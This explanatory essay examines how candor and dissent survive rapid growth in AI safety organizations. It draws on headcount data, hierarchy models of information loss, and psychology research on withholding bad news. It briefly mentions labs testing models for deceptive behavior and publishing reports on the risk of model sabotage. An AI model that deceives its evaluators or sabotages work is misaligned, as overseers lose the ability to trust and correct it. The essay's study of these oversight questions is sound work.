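# Candor and internal disagreement in growing AI safety organizations

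## What candor means in an AI safety organization, and how fast these organizations have grown

An AI safety organization is one whose stated purpose includes reducing the risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some are small research groups, such as METR, a California nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deceptive behavior. The UK AI Security Institute does similar testing for the British government. The largest are frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A lab counts as a safety organization here because of its stated aims. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before selling shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term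 benefit. Anthropic's directors must balance that purpose against stockholders' financial interests.

In all of these organizations, the people who find a problem with a model are often junior, and the people who decide what to do about it are senior. In a group of twenty they eat lunch together, but in a company of several thousand they may never have met. What the junior person noticed then has to pass through other people to reach the top, and some of it gets lost or softened on the way. The question for anyone running such an organization is how much gets lost as it grows, and which remedies have been shown to recover it. Most of the measured evidence comes from research on other kinds of organization, because the AI labs have so far produced policies and disputes but little measurement.

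### Voice, silence, dissent and candor

Four words need definitions because people use them interchangeably in everyday speech, and an invented case helps to distinguish them. A team of six has until Friday to find out whether a new model can carry out a class of dangerous tasks well enough to require stricter safeguards. The company requires those safeguards at a 40% success rate, and the model scores 20%. Then a junior researcher notices that the test allowed the model only one attempt at each task. When she allows ten, the rate rises to 45%.

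Voice means telling someone with the power to act about a problem, an idea or a disagreement. The researcher uses voice if she takes the 45% to her team lead, who can order new tests. Complaining to a friend on another team does not count, because the friend can do nothing about it. The term became common through the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 contrasted voice with exit, in which an unhappy member leaves.

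Silence means knowingly withholding such information. The researcher sees the 45%, thinks about Friday, and leaves it out of the write-up. Her colleague who never thought to try ten attempts is not silent, because he has nothing to withhold. Managers can't tell the two cases apart, since the reported figure is 20% either way. But the cases need different remedies, because better training would help him and not her.

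Dissent is open disagreement with a decision or with what most of the group thinks. Suppose the team lead sees both figures, argues that no real user would get ten clean attempts, and recommends release. The researcher dissents when she says in the meeting that she thinks this is wrong. She has the same facts as everyone else but judges them differently.

Candor is saying what one believes, including the unwelcome parts, plainly enough that the listener understands it the same way. A person can use her voice, in the sense of speaking up, and still leave out or soften too much of the truth to be candid. An employee who writes "Additional attempts may yield some improvement" has used her voice. A candid employee would write that the score more than doubled, crossed the threshold, and might go higher with more attempts. Both statements are true, but an executive who reads only the mild one will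 probably approve the release.

Candor in an organization means telling decision-makers things that would change their decisions. It doesn't require people to voice every passing thought, and an organization where they did would get little done. Whether people are candid depends partly on psychological safety, a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes or disagree without being punished.

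### Safety frameworks and the people who run the tests

The 40% line in the invented case would normally appear in a safety framework, which is a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Anthropic (2023) released the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023 and had reached version 3.2 by the end of April 2026. In such a framework, the lab names a level of ability that would be dangerous without extra precautions and promises to take those precautions if a model reaches it. One of Anthropic's levels has been the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Staff test new models against these levels. Under the versions in force until February 2026, Anthropic had to adopt stronger security and stronger controls on misuse when a model crossed certain of these thresholds. Version 3.0, a complete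 rewrite, introduced published Risk Reports, which quantify the risk across all the models the company has deployed.

Every later step in this sequence depends on the testing. Whoever ran the tests knows things that the report may leave out, such as how many attempts the model got, whether anyone tried a better prompt, and whether the result looked odd. A senior reviewer can check the report's arithmetic but not a doubt that the tester never wrote down. If the tests understate what a model can do, the lab can follow its framework exactly and still apply the wrong safeguards.

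This dependence has grown as the models have improved. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for AI research ability. In the same announcement, it said that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The company had already promised a separate report on the risk of sabotage by models of this class, so that it would not rely entirely on those assessments, and it published one for Opus 4.6. A subjective assessment is harder to pass up a hierarchy intact than a test score, because the reasons for it, and the reservations, are in somebody's head. The more a framework relies on judgment, the more it needs the people closest to the model to voice their concerns.

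### Three kinds of message

"Raising concerns" covers at least three activities, though organizations tend to speak of it as one. A channel that works for one activity can be useless for another.

The simplest kind of bad news is factual, such as a failed test or a safeguard that does not work. Someone can check again to settle whether it is true. It need not be anyone's fault, although the person whose project it delays may still feel accused. It matters most that people report the news early and without softening it.

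Disagreement about a decision is harder, because people with the same facts can weigh them differently. They may disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release, and further testing may not settle the question. The dissenter can reasonably expect a hearing from someone able to change the decision, but not that the decision will change. For outsiders judging a lab, a former employee's account of an overruled objection is therefore not by itself evidence that management failed to hear or understand it, since management may have understood the objection and decided otherwise.

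A report that someone has broken a rule is different again, because it accuses someone, perhaps the reporter's own manager. Someone who is not implicated needs to decide whether the rule was broken, and the reporter needs protection against retaliation, meaning harm at work for speaking up. Formal procedures suit this kind of message best. OpenAI (2026) announced a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January and described protection for staff who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company policy. It said that the compliance, legal, employee relations and security departments handle reported violations, but it named no department to handle the concern that a release is a mistake even though it is lawful and follows company policy. Anthropic also has a separate policy for reports that the company has broken the RSP.

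One event can prompt all three messages. In October 2024 Anthropic published a list of the places where it had fallen short of the letter of its own framework during the first year. One was a round of evaluations that finished three days after the three-month interval ended. A tester on that round could have told her manager that the tests were not yet good enough, which is a fact. She could have argued for or against taking the extra days. Or she could have reported that the company was about to miss a deadline it had publicly set itself. Anthropic explained that the delay let its teams get more out of the models, which made the evaluations better. It then lengthened the interval to six months.

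The other entries are just as undramatic. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as best-of-N (taking the best of several attempts) and chain-of-thought prompting (having the model reason in writing before it answers). Tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold scaling buffer that the policy required as a margin for further growth in the models. Anthropic had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in the policy with others it considered stronger, without amending the policy. The policy was ambiguous about whether this required an amendment, so one researcher could have seen the change as a breach and another as an improvement.

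Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk to the safety of its models. That may well be right, but the company was assessing itself. The list also omits who noticed each problem, how early, and whether anyone had hesitated to mention it. It is decent evidence that small failures can surface at Anthropic and even reach the public, but a list of disclosed failures can't show what share never surface.

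Putting a message in the wrong category probably also causes problems. If a researcher reports a disagreement as a violation, an investigator will look for a broken rule, find none and close the case. If she presents a real violation to her manager as a difference of opinion, the manager may treat it as one and simply make a decision.

### Headcount, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has the best-documented growth of any of these organizations. It began 2023 with 85 employees and had 300 later that year, according to Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*. It had roughly 940 at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the company's registration filing, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The only figure between those dates is a columnist's round number of about 2,000, from Olson's *Anthropic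 has roughly 2,000 employees* (2026), and it deserves less weight than the others.

| Date | Anthropic staff | Possible pairs of colleagues | Minimum share hired since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 3,570 | – |
| Later in 2023 | 300 | 44,850 | 72% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | about 441,000 | 68% |
| February 2026 | 2,000 | about 2 million | 53% |
| September 30, 2026 | 5,300 | about 14 million | 62% |

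The last two columns are calculated from the headcounts. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so the number of relationships needed for everyone to know everyone grows roughly with the square of the headcount. Anthropic's staff grew about 62-fold over the period, and the number of possible pairs grew nearly 4,000-fold. The share of newcomers assumes that nobody left, so any departures would make the true share higher.

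Anthropic's headcount doubled about every seven and a half months over the whole period. Fewer than one in five of the people working there in September 2026 could have been there when the company published its list of lapses in October 2024. Most of the current staff had to learn whatever habits of frankness the early staff had developed secondhand, from colleagues who were often fairly new too.

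OpenAI started larger and has grown more slowly, though still quickly by ordinary standards. According to Pasricha, it had 375 employees in February 2023 and 770 later that year. By 2026 it had about 4,500, twelve times as many as in early 2023.

The independent testing bodies are much smaller than the labs. As of 2025, METR and Apollo Research each had tens of staff, and the UK AI Security Institute had somewhat over a hundred technical staff. These order-of-magnitude figures are precise enough for comparison with the labs but not for tracking growth.

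There is no agreed size above which the people in an organization can no longer all know each other. People usually cite 150, the number of stable relationships that the anthropologist Robin Dunbar thought one person could maintain. Dunbar extrapolated it from the relation between brain size and group size in other primates, and later reanalyses have produced ranges so wide that it is hard to defend any single number. Anthropic passed 150 during 2023 and OpenAI before February of that year, and both now have at least thirty times that many people, so the precise threshold hardly matters for them. METR and Apollo Research were still below 150 in 2025. The UK institute was near it, so whether it had passed the threshold depends on which number one uses.

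Headcount is only a crude measure of how hard it is to be candid. A team that tests models inside a company of 5,300 can be as small as the whole of Apollo Research, and its members may know one another just as well, but they probably no longer know the people who decide whether to release a model. Being small doesn't guarantee candor either. In a group of fifteen friends, news spreads easily, but it can be harder to tell someone that his project failed because he is a friend.

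As staff numbers have grown, so has the amount of money at stake when someone delivers an unwelcome message. Anthropic took in $16.286 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $90 million a day, compared with $1.163 billion in the same months of 2025, EconoTimes reported from the filing. A researcher who says "do not release" is now making a far more expensive request than her predecessor did in 2023, quite possibly to people she has never met.

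## How size and added layers of management weaken information

Fifty people make 1,225 possible pairs, and 500 people make 124,750. People can't maintain that many working relationships, so growing organizations appoint managers. A hierarchy of 500 people needs only 499 reporting lines, one for everybody except the person at the top, and each message has an obvious path. But most messages now have to go through somebody else.

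The number of other people a message goes through depends on the span of control, which is the number of people who report directly to one manager. With a span of 7, the person at the top oversees 7 managers, who together oversee 49 people, making 57 people on three levels. A fourth level brings the total to 400 and a fifth to 2,801. Each level of management between the most junior staff and the top is a layer, so the organization of 57 has one layer and the organization of 2,801 has three.

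| Levels | Layers in between | People, span of 4 | People, span of 7 | People, span of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 21 | 57 | 157 |
| 4 | 2 | 85 | 400 | 1,885 |
| 5 | 3 | 341 | 2,801 | 22,621 |
| 6 | 4 | 1,365 | 19,608 | 271,453 |
| 7 | 5 | 5,461 | 137,257 | 3,257,437 |

A company of 5,300 people, about the size of Anthropic, would need seven levels at a span of 4, six at a span of 7 and five at a span of 12. In real organizations the span varies, and one manager may have three reports while another has fifteen. Still, the number of levels grows slowly compared with the number of staff. At a span of 7, someone who joins at 57 people and stays until 2,801 sees the staff grow nearly fifty-fold but only two levels added, and may well feel that the structure has hardly changed.

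### Whether 150 people is a threshold

People who run growing organizations often expect trouble to start at about 150 staff, because of Dunbar's extrapolation from primates. The extrapolation rests on the finding that primate species with a relatively large neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tend to live in larger groups. Dunbar's explanation was that keeping track of relationships takes brain capacity, so brain size limits how many a person can maintain. The genetics paper *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations*, which borrows Dunbar's result, gives the figure for humans as 148, with a 95% confidence interval from 100 to 230.

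Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *‘Dunbar's number’ deconstructed*, repeated the extrapolation with larger datasets and two statistical methods. One method gave average group sizes between 69 and 109, with 95% intervals that ranged from about 4 to 520 people. The other gave averages between 16 and 42, with intervals that ranged from 2 to 336. The version closest to Dunbar's original argument gave an average of 69, with an interval from 4 to 292. They also pointed out that the estimates are averages, so even a precise figure of 150 would not be a maximum.

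The primate argument fails for this reason, but the number has other support. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* collects direct counts of people's personal networks, including counts from Christmas card lists (154 people), European phone records (134) and email (250). The averages run from 78 to 250, with an overall mean of about 154. These counts don't depend on primate brains, but they include relatives and old friends, which makes them a poor guide to how many colleagues someone can know. The Swedish Tax Authority reorganized its offices to stay under 150 people, and Lindenfors and colleagues remarked that this assumed the staff had no family or friends outside work.

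Suppose the estimate of 150 relationships per person is right and half of them are outside work, which leaves 75 colleagues. An employee then knows half the staff in an organization of 150, a quarter in one of 300 and 1.4% in one of 5,300. The share falls as the organization grows, with no sudden drop at 150 or any other size.

The economist Anthony Downs gave a more useful definition of size in *A Theory of Bureaucracy* (1964). He called an organization large when its highest-ranking members personally know less than half of the others. A chief executive can check this in an hour with a staff list.

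The best size for a single group also depends on how hard it is to communicate. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* (2019) models the output of a group of *N* people as μ*N*^β − λ*N*². The first term is what they produce, and the second is the output lost to coordination, which grows with the number of pairs. In the simplest case, where β = 1, output peaks at *N* = μ/(2λ), so halving the loss per pair (λ) doubles the best size. A firm whose staff share an office and write things down could therefore stay informal at a larger size than a scattered, secretive one. Firms would do better to track which staff still know each other than to rely on the number 150.

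### How fast growth adds to the problem

If headcount triples in a year and nobody leaves, two thirds of the staff at year's end are newcomers. Without departures, growth by a factor of *g* gives a newcomer share of 1 − 1/*g*. If 15 of every 100 original employees leave and headcount still triples, newcomers make up 72%.

The effect on relationships is larger. After a company triples in a year, only about one in nine possible pairs of employees were both there a year earlier. A company that takes ten years to triple grows by about 12% a year, so only about one employee in ten is in their first year at any time. Even with the same headcount and number of layers, the two companies can differ greatly in how well people know one another.

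A newcomer who finds an odd test result has to work out whether it is unusual for the organization, who would want to know, and whether going around their own manager is normal or insulting. Long-serving staff already know these things. When an organization grows fast, many of its managers are new too. A manager five weeks into the job may not realize from a researcher's tone that "I'm not sure about this one" is a serious warning, as a manager with five years' experience might. Fast growth adds managers to the chain, and it probably also makes each one less likely to pass a warning on.

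### What gets lost between levels

The psychologist Frederic Bartlett showed in 1920 and 1932 how badly messages survive retelling. He had people pass a story or an argument along a chain, each working only from the previous person's version. Names and numbers rarely lasted more than a few retellings, and conclusions sometimes turned into their opposites. In a version with drawings, an owl became a recognizable cat after eighteen copies. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important, and none of them was knowingly withholding anything. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) recounts these experiments and cites a 2014 review that found the same pattern in virtually every later experiment.

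Gordon Tullock, an economist who had worked for nine years in the US Foreign Service, applied the idea to government in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). He called the process "whispering down the lane". According to Haeffele and Hobson's Econlib essay, he argued that errors grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

Downs was more concerned with what officials choose to leave out. He argued that officials inevitably distort what they pass upward and that these distortions tend to accumulate over many levels, so the people at the top get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed. In a later book, *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), he added that shortening alone can do damage, because a message condensed by many officials in turn ends up very different from the original, according to a passage cited in the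 Nautilus Institute's *Axiom 6*.

If each of six levels of management passes on half of what it receives, 1/64 of the information reaches the top. This might be fine, since leaders don't need most of the detail, unless managers filter out more bad news than good. Suppose the bottom level produces equal amounts of good and bad news, and each of six levels passes on all the good news but only half the bad. The executive then hears 64 pieces of good news for each piece of bad news, although no manager withheld more than half of the bad news they received.

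Downs was writing about bureaus, large organizations whose output has no market price. A whole company is not a bureau, but he noted that a department inside one can be, and gave Chevrolet's public relations department as an example. A team inside an AI lab that tests for dangerous capabilities is in much the same position, because nobody buys its reports.

The economist Oliver Williamson turned the idea into a model of how large a firm can get. In a 1967 article, he defined control, written α, as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn give an example with three people. If 90% of the top person's instructions reach the middle person intact, and 95% of those reach the worker intact, then the worker receives 85.5% of the original instructions (0.90 × 0.95). When α is the same at every step, the bottom level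 of a firm with *n* levels carries out α^(*n* − 1) of the top person's intentions. At α = 0.9, that is 81% with three levels and 53% with seven.

If a firm with a span of 7 adds a level, its workforce and wage bill both grow about sevenfold, but its useful output grows only 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 times. Every further level repeats the shortfall, until the extra output no longer pays for the extra wages. Williamson concluded that this cumulative loss limits the size of firms.

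Williamson gave two reasons for the loss of information, and neither requires dishonesty. Each new level of management adds another retelling between the executive and the facts. And an executive who was already fully occupied can take in reports from the new parts of the firm only by giving up detail about the old ones. He said the loss would occur even if everyone had the same goals, and that conflicting goals would make it worse. AI safety organizations often hire people for their commitment to the mission, and might expect that shared commitment to prevent the loss.

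Removing layers also loses some information, because each remaining manager has more subordinates. A manager who goes from five subordinates to ten has half as much time for each and is more likely to misunderstand them. A flatter organization loses less information overall only if these misunderstandings lose less than the removed layers did.

Other economists disputed Williamson's limit. Calvo and Wellisz argued in 1978 that it depends on how supervision works and disappears if employees can't tell when someone is checking on them. Marris and Mueller argued in 1980 that errors add up along the chain without compounding, and that monitoring can limit them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject both arguments, the second partly because they say a copy can't be more faithful than its original. That is true of a message that only travels along the chain, but it is less convincing when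 a manager can go back to the source, for example by reading the raw test logs. Tullock preferred a similar remedy for the difficulty of supervising a hierarchy, which was for superiors to review their subordinates' work at random and without warning.

The loss also varies with the kind of information. *The Transmission of Control through Organizational Hierarchy* used 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments to compare two ways of managing people, by measuring their results and by watching how they work. Control by results passed through three levels with fairly little loss, but control by watching behavior showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. This is only indirect evidence, because the study looked at control passing down rather than warnings passing up. But it fits the suspicion that a test score will pass through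 a hierarchy with less loss than a tester's unease about the score.

Official organization charts probably understate how many layers information passes through. Light (2017), in *People on People on People*, counted the layers above front-line US government staff. In 2002, nurses in veterans' hospitals reported upward through nine formal layers and air traffic controllers through twelve. When Light included informal gatekeepers, such as chiefs of staff, each group reported through nineteen. Light did not measure how much information was lost along the way, but the count is a reason to ask who controls an executive's calendar and inbox before concluding that a company has only four layers.

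### One warning and several routes

Suppose a junior researcher's warning has to pass through five managers to reach the chief executive, and each manager passes it on with probability 0.8. The chance that it arrives is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so about two thirds of such warnings would be lost even though each manager is fairly reliable.

If the researcher also has a second route, through five other managers who are just as reliable, the warning is lost only when both routes fail. Each route fails 67% of the time, so both fail 45% of the time (0.67 × 0.67), and the warning arrives 55% of the time. With three routes, it arrives 70% of the time.

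| Arrangement | Chance that the warning arrives |
|---|---|
| One route, five managers | 33% |
| Two independent routes | 55% |
| Three independent routes | 70% |
| Two routes that share their last manager | 52% |
| Two routes with a correlation of 0.5 | 44% |
| One route, each manager passing on 90% | 59% |
| One route, two managers | 64% |

These gains depend on the routes failing independently. If both end at the same senior manager, that person can stop a warning from either route, and adding more routes cannot raise its chance of getting through above 80%. Routes with no one in common can also fail together, because both sets of managers may be trying to meet the same release date, or may have learned from the same colleagues that results like this one are usually noise. The two routes then tend to drop the same warnings. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two outcomes, the second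 route adds 11 percentage points instead of 22, and with perfect correlation it adds nothing.

The last two rows suggest that making each manager somewhat more reliable, or letting the researcher skip three of the five, helps slightly more than adding a complete second route. Downs argued, however, that duplicate channels and ways around middle management are necessary even though they look inefficient, because leaders need them to find out how much the official channel distorts information. If a warning arrives only by the side route, the executive learns that the main one failed to deliver it.

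### Where filtering helps

In a large organization, somebody has to choose what the chief executive reads, even if all staff can write to the executive directly. A chief executive who sets aside five hours a week for messages from staff can give three minutes to each of 100 people, but only about three seconds to each of 5,300.

In another invented case, staff raise 1,000 matters in a week, 10 of them important, and the executive has time to read 50. If she picks 50 at random, she will see 0.5 important matters on average. If a layer of managers instead passes on 80% of the important matters and 4% of the rest, about 48 will reach her, 8 of them important. The 0.8 pass rate that did so much harm across five managers is therefore a large improvement over random reading when there is only one layer.

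A second layer with the same habits would send her about eight matters, about six of them important. It would save her from reading 40 items she had time to read, but lose one or two she needed. Layers exist for other reasons, such as coordinating work and looking after staff, but as filters they are worth having only while the people above them have too much to read.

Mises Wire uses intelligence agencies to describe the ideal case, in which each rank picks out what matters most until the president gets a two-page memo distilled from the work of hundreds of thousands of agents. Tullock objected that nobody had asked whether each official has an incentive to pass on the best material. Managers probably filter well when they have no stake in the matter, as with requests for more computing power for someone else's project, but they have a harder time being fair to a report that their own project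 is unsafe.

Filtering also fails when a message matters only in combination with others. If three teams each see a model behave strangely once, each team's manager may sensibly decide that one incident isn't worth reporting, and more careful managers would do the same. Someone has to look at the unfiltered incidents together, or at least a sample of them.

### When a report has to match the boss's opinion

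Information can become distorted even with only one manager in the chain and without the mum effect, people's greater reluctance to pass on bad news than good. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how ordinary performance reviews can cause this distortion.

Suppose a manager has to estimate how often a new model succeeds at a dangerous task, and the company requires stricter safeguards at 40%. Her rough guess is 30%, and she asks an analyst to run tests. Because she can't observe the true rate, at review time she judges the analyst partly by how close his figure came to hers. This makes some sense. Careful work tends to bring an analyst closer to the truth, and her guess is usually somewhere near it too, so a large gap between the two figures is some evidence of sloppiness.

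But the analyst has heard her say that anything over a third would surprise her. His tests give 60%, and he reports 40%. If she gives her own estimate and his equal weight, an honest report would have moved her to 45%, above the line, but his report moves her to 35%, below it. She is also more confident than before, because his report seems to confirm her view. If she had expected a high result, the same pressure would have made him shade a low one upward.

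Prendergast concluded that pay based on a manager's subjective judgment gives people a reason to work hard, but also a reason to agree with the manager. A firm may therefore do better to give up incentive pay to preserve honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can get both effort and truthful reports. Their result is less reassuring for a company whose managers write ordinary reviews rather than use such a contract.

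With more layers, a report passes through more managers, and each can shift its figures toward what their own boss already thinks. This is one way leaders come to hear their own preconceptions, as Downs described. Managers can only shift a figure this way if they have some idea of what their boss thinks, so a boss can reduce the distortion by keeping her own estimate to herself until the report is in. That is harder for a chief executive who publishes essays about how dangerous AI is, because everyone in the company can read them.

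Judging analysts against what later turns out to be true would remove the incentive to agree. A manager can do this with a forecast of next year's test scores. It works much less well for judging whether a model is safe to release, because a release may go well only by luck.

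## Why people withhold or soften bad news

A warning can also fail because the person who has it is reluctant to deliver it. This reluctance appears even between strangers who have no power over each other, and having a boss and hoping for promotion seem to make it stronger.

### The mum effect

In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited 36 people, supposedly to compare deodorants. While each one worked, an experimenter came in and announced that another participant, Glenn Lester, should call home at once for very good news. In the other version, the news was very bad. The experimenters left, saying they would look for Lester, and soon an accomplice playing Lester walked in.

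All but one of the participants told the recipient that he had a message. According to Head, Griffin and Bateman's *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (1984), 82% of those with good news also told him that it was good. Only 26% of those with bad news told him that it was bad, even when he asked whether they knew anything else about the call. According to The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect*, nine people gave him the full good news as soon as he walked in, but only two gave him the full bad news then.

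Rosen and Tesser called the reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect, after "keeping mum". In their experiment, most participants with bad news gave the recipient a true message but left out the part he most needed. Similarly, a tester might report "some improvement" without giving the figure.

In a 1972 follow-up, Tesser, Rosen and Conlee had each participant wait with two accomplices, one of whom was expecting news. When the other accomplice came back first, 85% of participants told that person whether the news was good or bad. When the one expecting news came back first, everyone shared good news but only half shared bad news. People were fairly willing to discuss bad news with someone it didn't concern. In an organization, a whole team could therefore know a project is failing before the person in charge does.

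People may also be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it matters most. *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown* describes an experiment in which researchers left postcards, as if lost, on public transport in five European cities. Strangers sent on cards with good news more often than cards with bad news, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid.

### Fear of blame, guilt and concern for the recipient

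In 1975 Tesser and Rosen listed several possible reasons for the effect. People may feel guilty about bringing bad news or expect the recipient to think worse of them. They may want to avoid upsetting the recipient or spoiling their own mood. They may also be unsure whether it is their place to deliver the news.

Charles Bond and Evan Anderson tested whether people hesitate to deliver bad news because of private discomfort or because they worry about how they look to others. They had participants give test results to an accomplice. Participants who believed that the accomplice could see them through a two-way mirror were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones. Those who believed they were out of sight delivered both at the same speed. Guilt and sympathy ought to slow people down even when nobody is watching, so this result suggests that the delay came from concern about appearances.

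Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, found the opposite. Students imagined that they had accidentally seen a close friend's exam score and that the friend now wanted to know it. Among the 309 students analyzed, average reluctance to tell the friend was 5.44 on a seven-point scale when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance strongly (standardized coefficient 0.79), fear of blame predicted it weakly (0.12), and fear of seeming insensitive had no reliable effect. But a friend who fails an exam has little reason to blame the person who mentions the score, so this scenario was a weak test of fear of blame.

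Differences in measurement may explain part of the disagreement. Dibble measured what people said they would feel, and people may prefer to report the kinder motive. *Sharing Good and Bad News with Friends and Strangers* (2013) instead timed real conversations between 165 pairs of women. The mum effect appeared equally among friends and strangers, and the results fit concern about appearances better. But that concern can't fully explain the effect, because a stranger who mails a lost postcard has no need to impress anyone.

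People at work probably withhold bad news both to protect themselves and to spare others. A researcher may hide a flaw in a colleague's safeguard because she fears for her career, or because she likes him and knows he spent eight months on it. A promise of protection against retaliation doesn't address the second reason.

A clear duty to report may help with both. In Head and colleagues' own experiment, 35 students played middle managers who were explicitly told to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. They delivered bad news face to face more often than by phone or memo, although the researchers had expected them to choose more distant methods. This small role-play is weak evidence about warnings to superiors, because the news traveled down the hierarchy. But a survey by Fulk and Mani of more than 300 employees at a public utility also suggests that clarity helps. According to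 The Decision Lab, employees who were less clear about their role reported distorting information more.

### Whether people dislike the messenger

People have reason to fear being blamed for bad news. *Shooting the Messenger* (John, Blunden and Liu, 2019) reports eleven experiments showing that people dislike those who bring bad news, even when the messengers are plainly innocent.

In the first experiment, participants could win $2 if a research assistant drew the right kind of number, odd or even, from a hat. The assistant then handed the number to a colleague, who only read it out. Participants who lost still rated this colleague as less likable than winners did. *"Shooting the messenger" is a psychological reality* (Warren, 2019) describes several of the later experiments. In one, participants imagined learning the results of a skin biopsy from one nurse while another nurse scheduled the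 next appointment. When the news was bad, they liked the first nurse less but not the second. In another, people who had guessed wrong in a bet about a newspaper headline thought that the assistant who told them had wanted them to lose. One of the studies also found that people judged bearers of bad news to be less competent, which may worry an employee more than being disliked.

John and colleagues think people dislike the bearer of bad news partly because they want bad luck to make sense, and the messenger is an available explanation. In support of this, they found that the dislike was stronger when the news was unexpected. It was weaker when recipients knew that the messenger meant well.

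These were brief encounters, many of them imaginary, and a manager who has worked with someone for four years may judge them more fairly. Still, the results suggest some practical habits. A testing team can say at the start of a project that the model could fail, so that a failure is less of a surprise. It may also help to state a motive that seems too obvious to mention, such as "I want this release to go well, which is why I'm showing you this now."

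### What employees keep from their managers

In 1962, William Read studied this question in companies. He asked 52 managers and their superiors which of the manager's problems were hardest, and treated agreement between them as a measure of accurate upward communication. The managers who most wanted promotion agreed least with their superiors, and this pattern was stronger when the manager did not trust the superior. Later studies have not always found it. If it holds in AI labs, fast growth could make it worse, because a company that doubles its staff in less than a year has many promotions to offer.

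For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 full-time employees who were taking part-time MBA classes. Of these, 34 (85%) had at least once felt unable to tell a superior about an issue they thought was important. The most common subject was the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%). Interviewees also kept quiet about problems with how the organization worked (35%), disagreement with company decisions (22.5%), and ethics or fairness (20%).

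Their most common worry was a label such as "troublemaker" (30%), not being fired. 27.5% feared damaging a relationship, 25% thought that speaking up would be futile, 22.5% feared punishment and 20% did not want to hurt or embarrass someone. Many gave more than one reason. Milliken and colleagues suggested that a label can do lasting damage because coworkers stop cooperating with a "troublemaker", whose work then suffers and seems to confirm the label. A company that bans retaliation can punish a manager for firing someone who spoke up, but it can hardly punish coworkers for no longer inviting that person to lunch.

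The sample was small, young and drawn from one university, so the percentages are rough. Of the 34 people who had kept quiet, 26 said that coworkers knew about the problem and were also uncomfortable raising it, which fits the experiment with the waiting room.

Software projects offer a more routine example, because their managers regularly have to tell executives whether the work is on schedule. Iacovou, Thompson and Smith surveyed 561 project managers in 2009 and found that better reporting went with better project performance, while optimistic bias lowered the quality of reports. The same three researchers and Mark Keil later wrote *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* for MIT Sloan Management Review. Kelly, in *Inconvenient Truths of Project Status Reporting*, quotes it as saying that project managers bias 60% of their reports, more than twice as often toward optimism as toward pessimism.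 That means more than 40% of reports are too optimistic, fewer than 20% are too pessimistic, and 40% are unbiased. An executive can't correct for this by assuming every project is a little worse off than reported, because that would misread the unbiased reports.

*Biased project status reports* (Anandasivam and Premm, 2009) describes a survey of 91 professionals in government agencies. As with the postcards, they were more likely to bias their reports where accurate information mattered most, on large, important projects that lacked controls.

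### Rules nobody remembers learning

People may keep quiet without weighing the risks at all. James Detert and Amy Edmondson, in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), argued that employees follow rules about authority that they learned from parents, teachers and earlier bosses and no longer question. From interviews at a high-technology company, they identified five:

- Criticizing a process will offend the person who created it.
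- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
- Don't go over the boss's head.
- Don't embarrass the boss in public.
- Speaking up will hurt your career.

Most of these are reasonable manners on their own, but together they can leave no acceptable moment to speak. Suppose a researcher finds on Wednesday that a model is more dangerous than the draft report states, and the release meeting is on Friday. She has run the test only once, so she waits for better data. By Friday she has it, but her boss is presenting the old figure to the executives, and she doesn't want to contradict him in front of them. Writing to the executives afterwards would mean going over his head, so she doesn't, and the wrong figure stands.

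*A multi-level approach to direct and indirect relationships between organizational voice climate* (Knoll, Neves and colleagues) measured belief in these rules among 696 employees in 129 teams at 67 organizations. Belief differed between teams and was weaker where managers seemed more open. But *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work* (Glassenberg, 2012) found no clustering by team in four organizations and concluded that the workplace has little effect on the rules. A good manager can weaken these beliefs if Knoll and colleagues are right, but has to work around them if Glassenberg is right. One way to work around them is to ask each person privately for doubts before a meeting, so that nobody has to interrupt it. This takes little effort and should help in either case.

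### Fear and futility

Some employees keep quiet because they fear punishment, and others because they think speaking up would change nothing. To their managers, both look like employees with nothing to report.

Milliken and colleagues compared the choice to weighing expected benefits against expected harms. A simple version shows why the difference between fear and futility matters. An employee speaks if *pb* > *qc*, where *p* is the chance that speaking changes something, *b* is how much she values the change, *q* is the chance of punishment and *c* is how much it would harm her. Suppose *b* is 10, *c* is 50, *p* is 20% and *q* is 10%. The expected benefit is 2 and the expected harm is 5, so she keeps quiet. Management could get her to speak either by reducing *q* to 2%, which lowers the expected harm to 1, or by raising *p* to 60%, which raises the expected benefit to 6.

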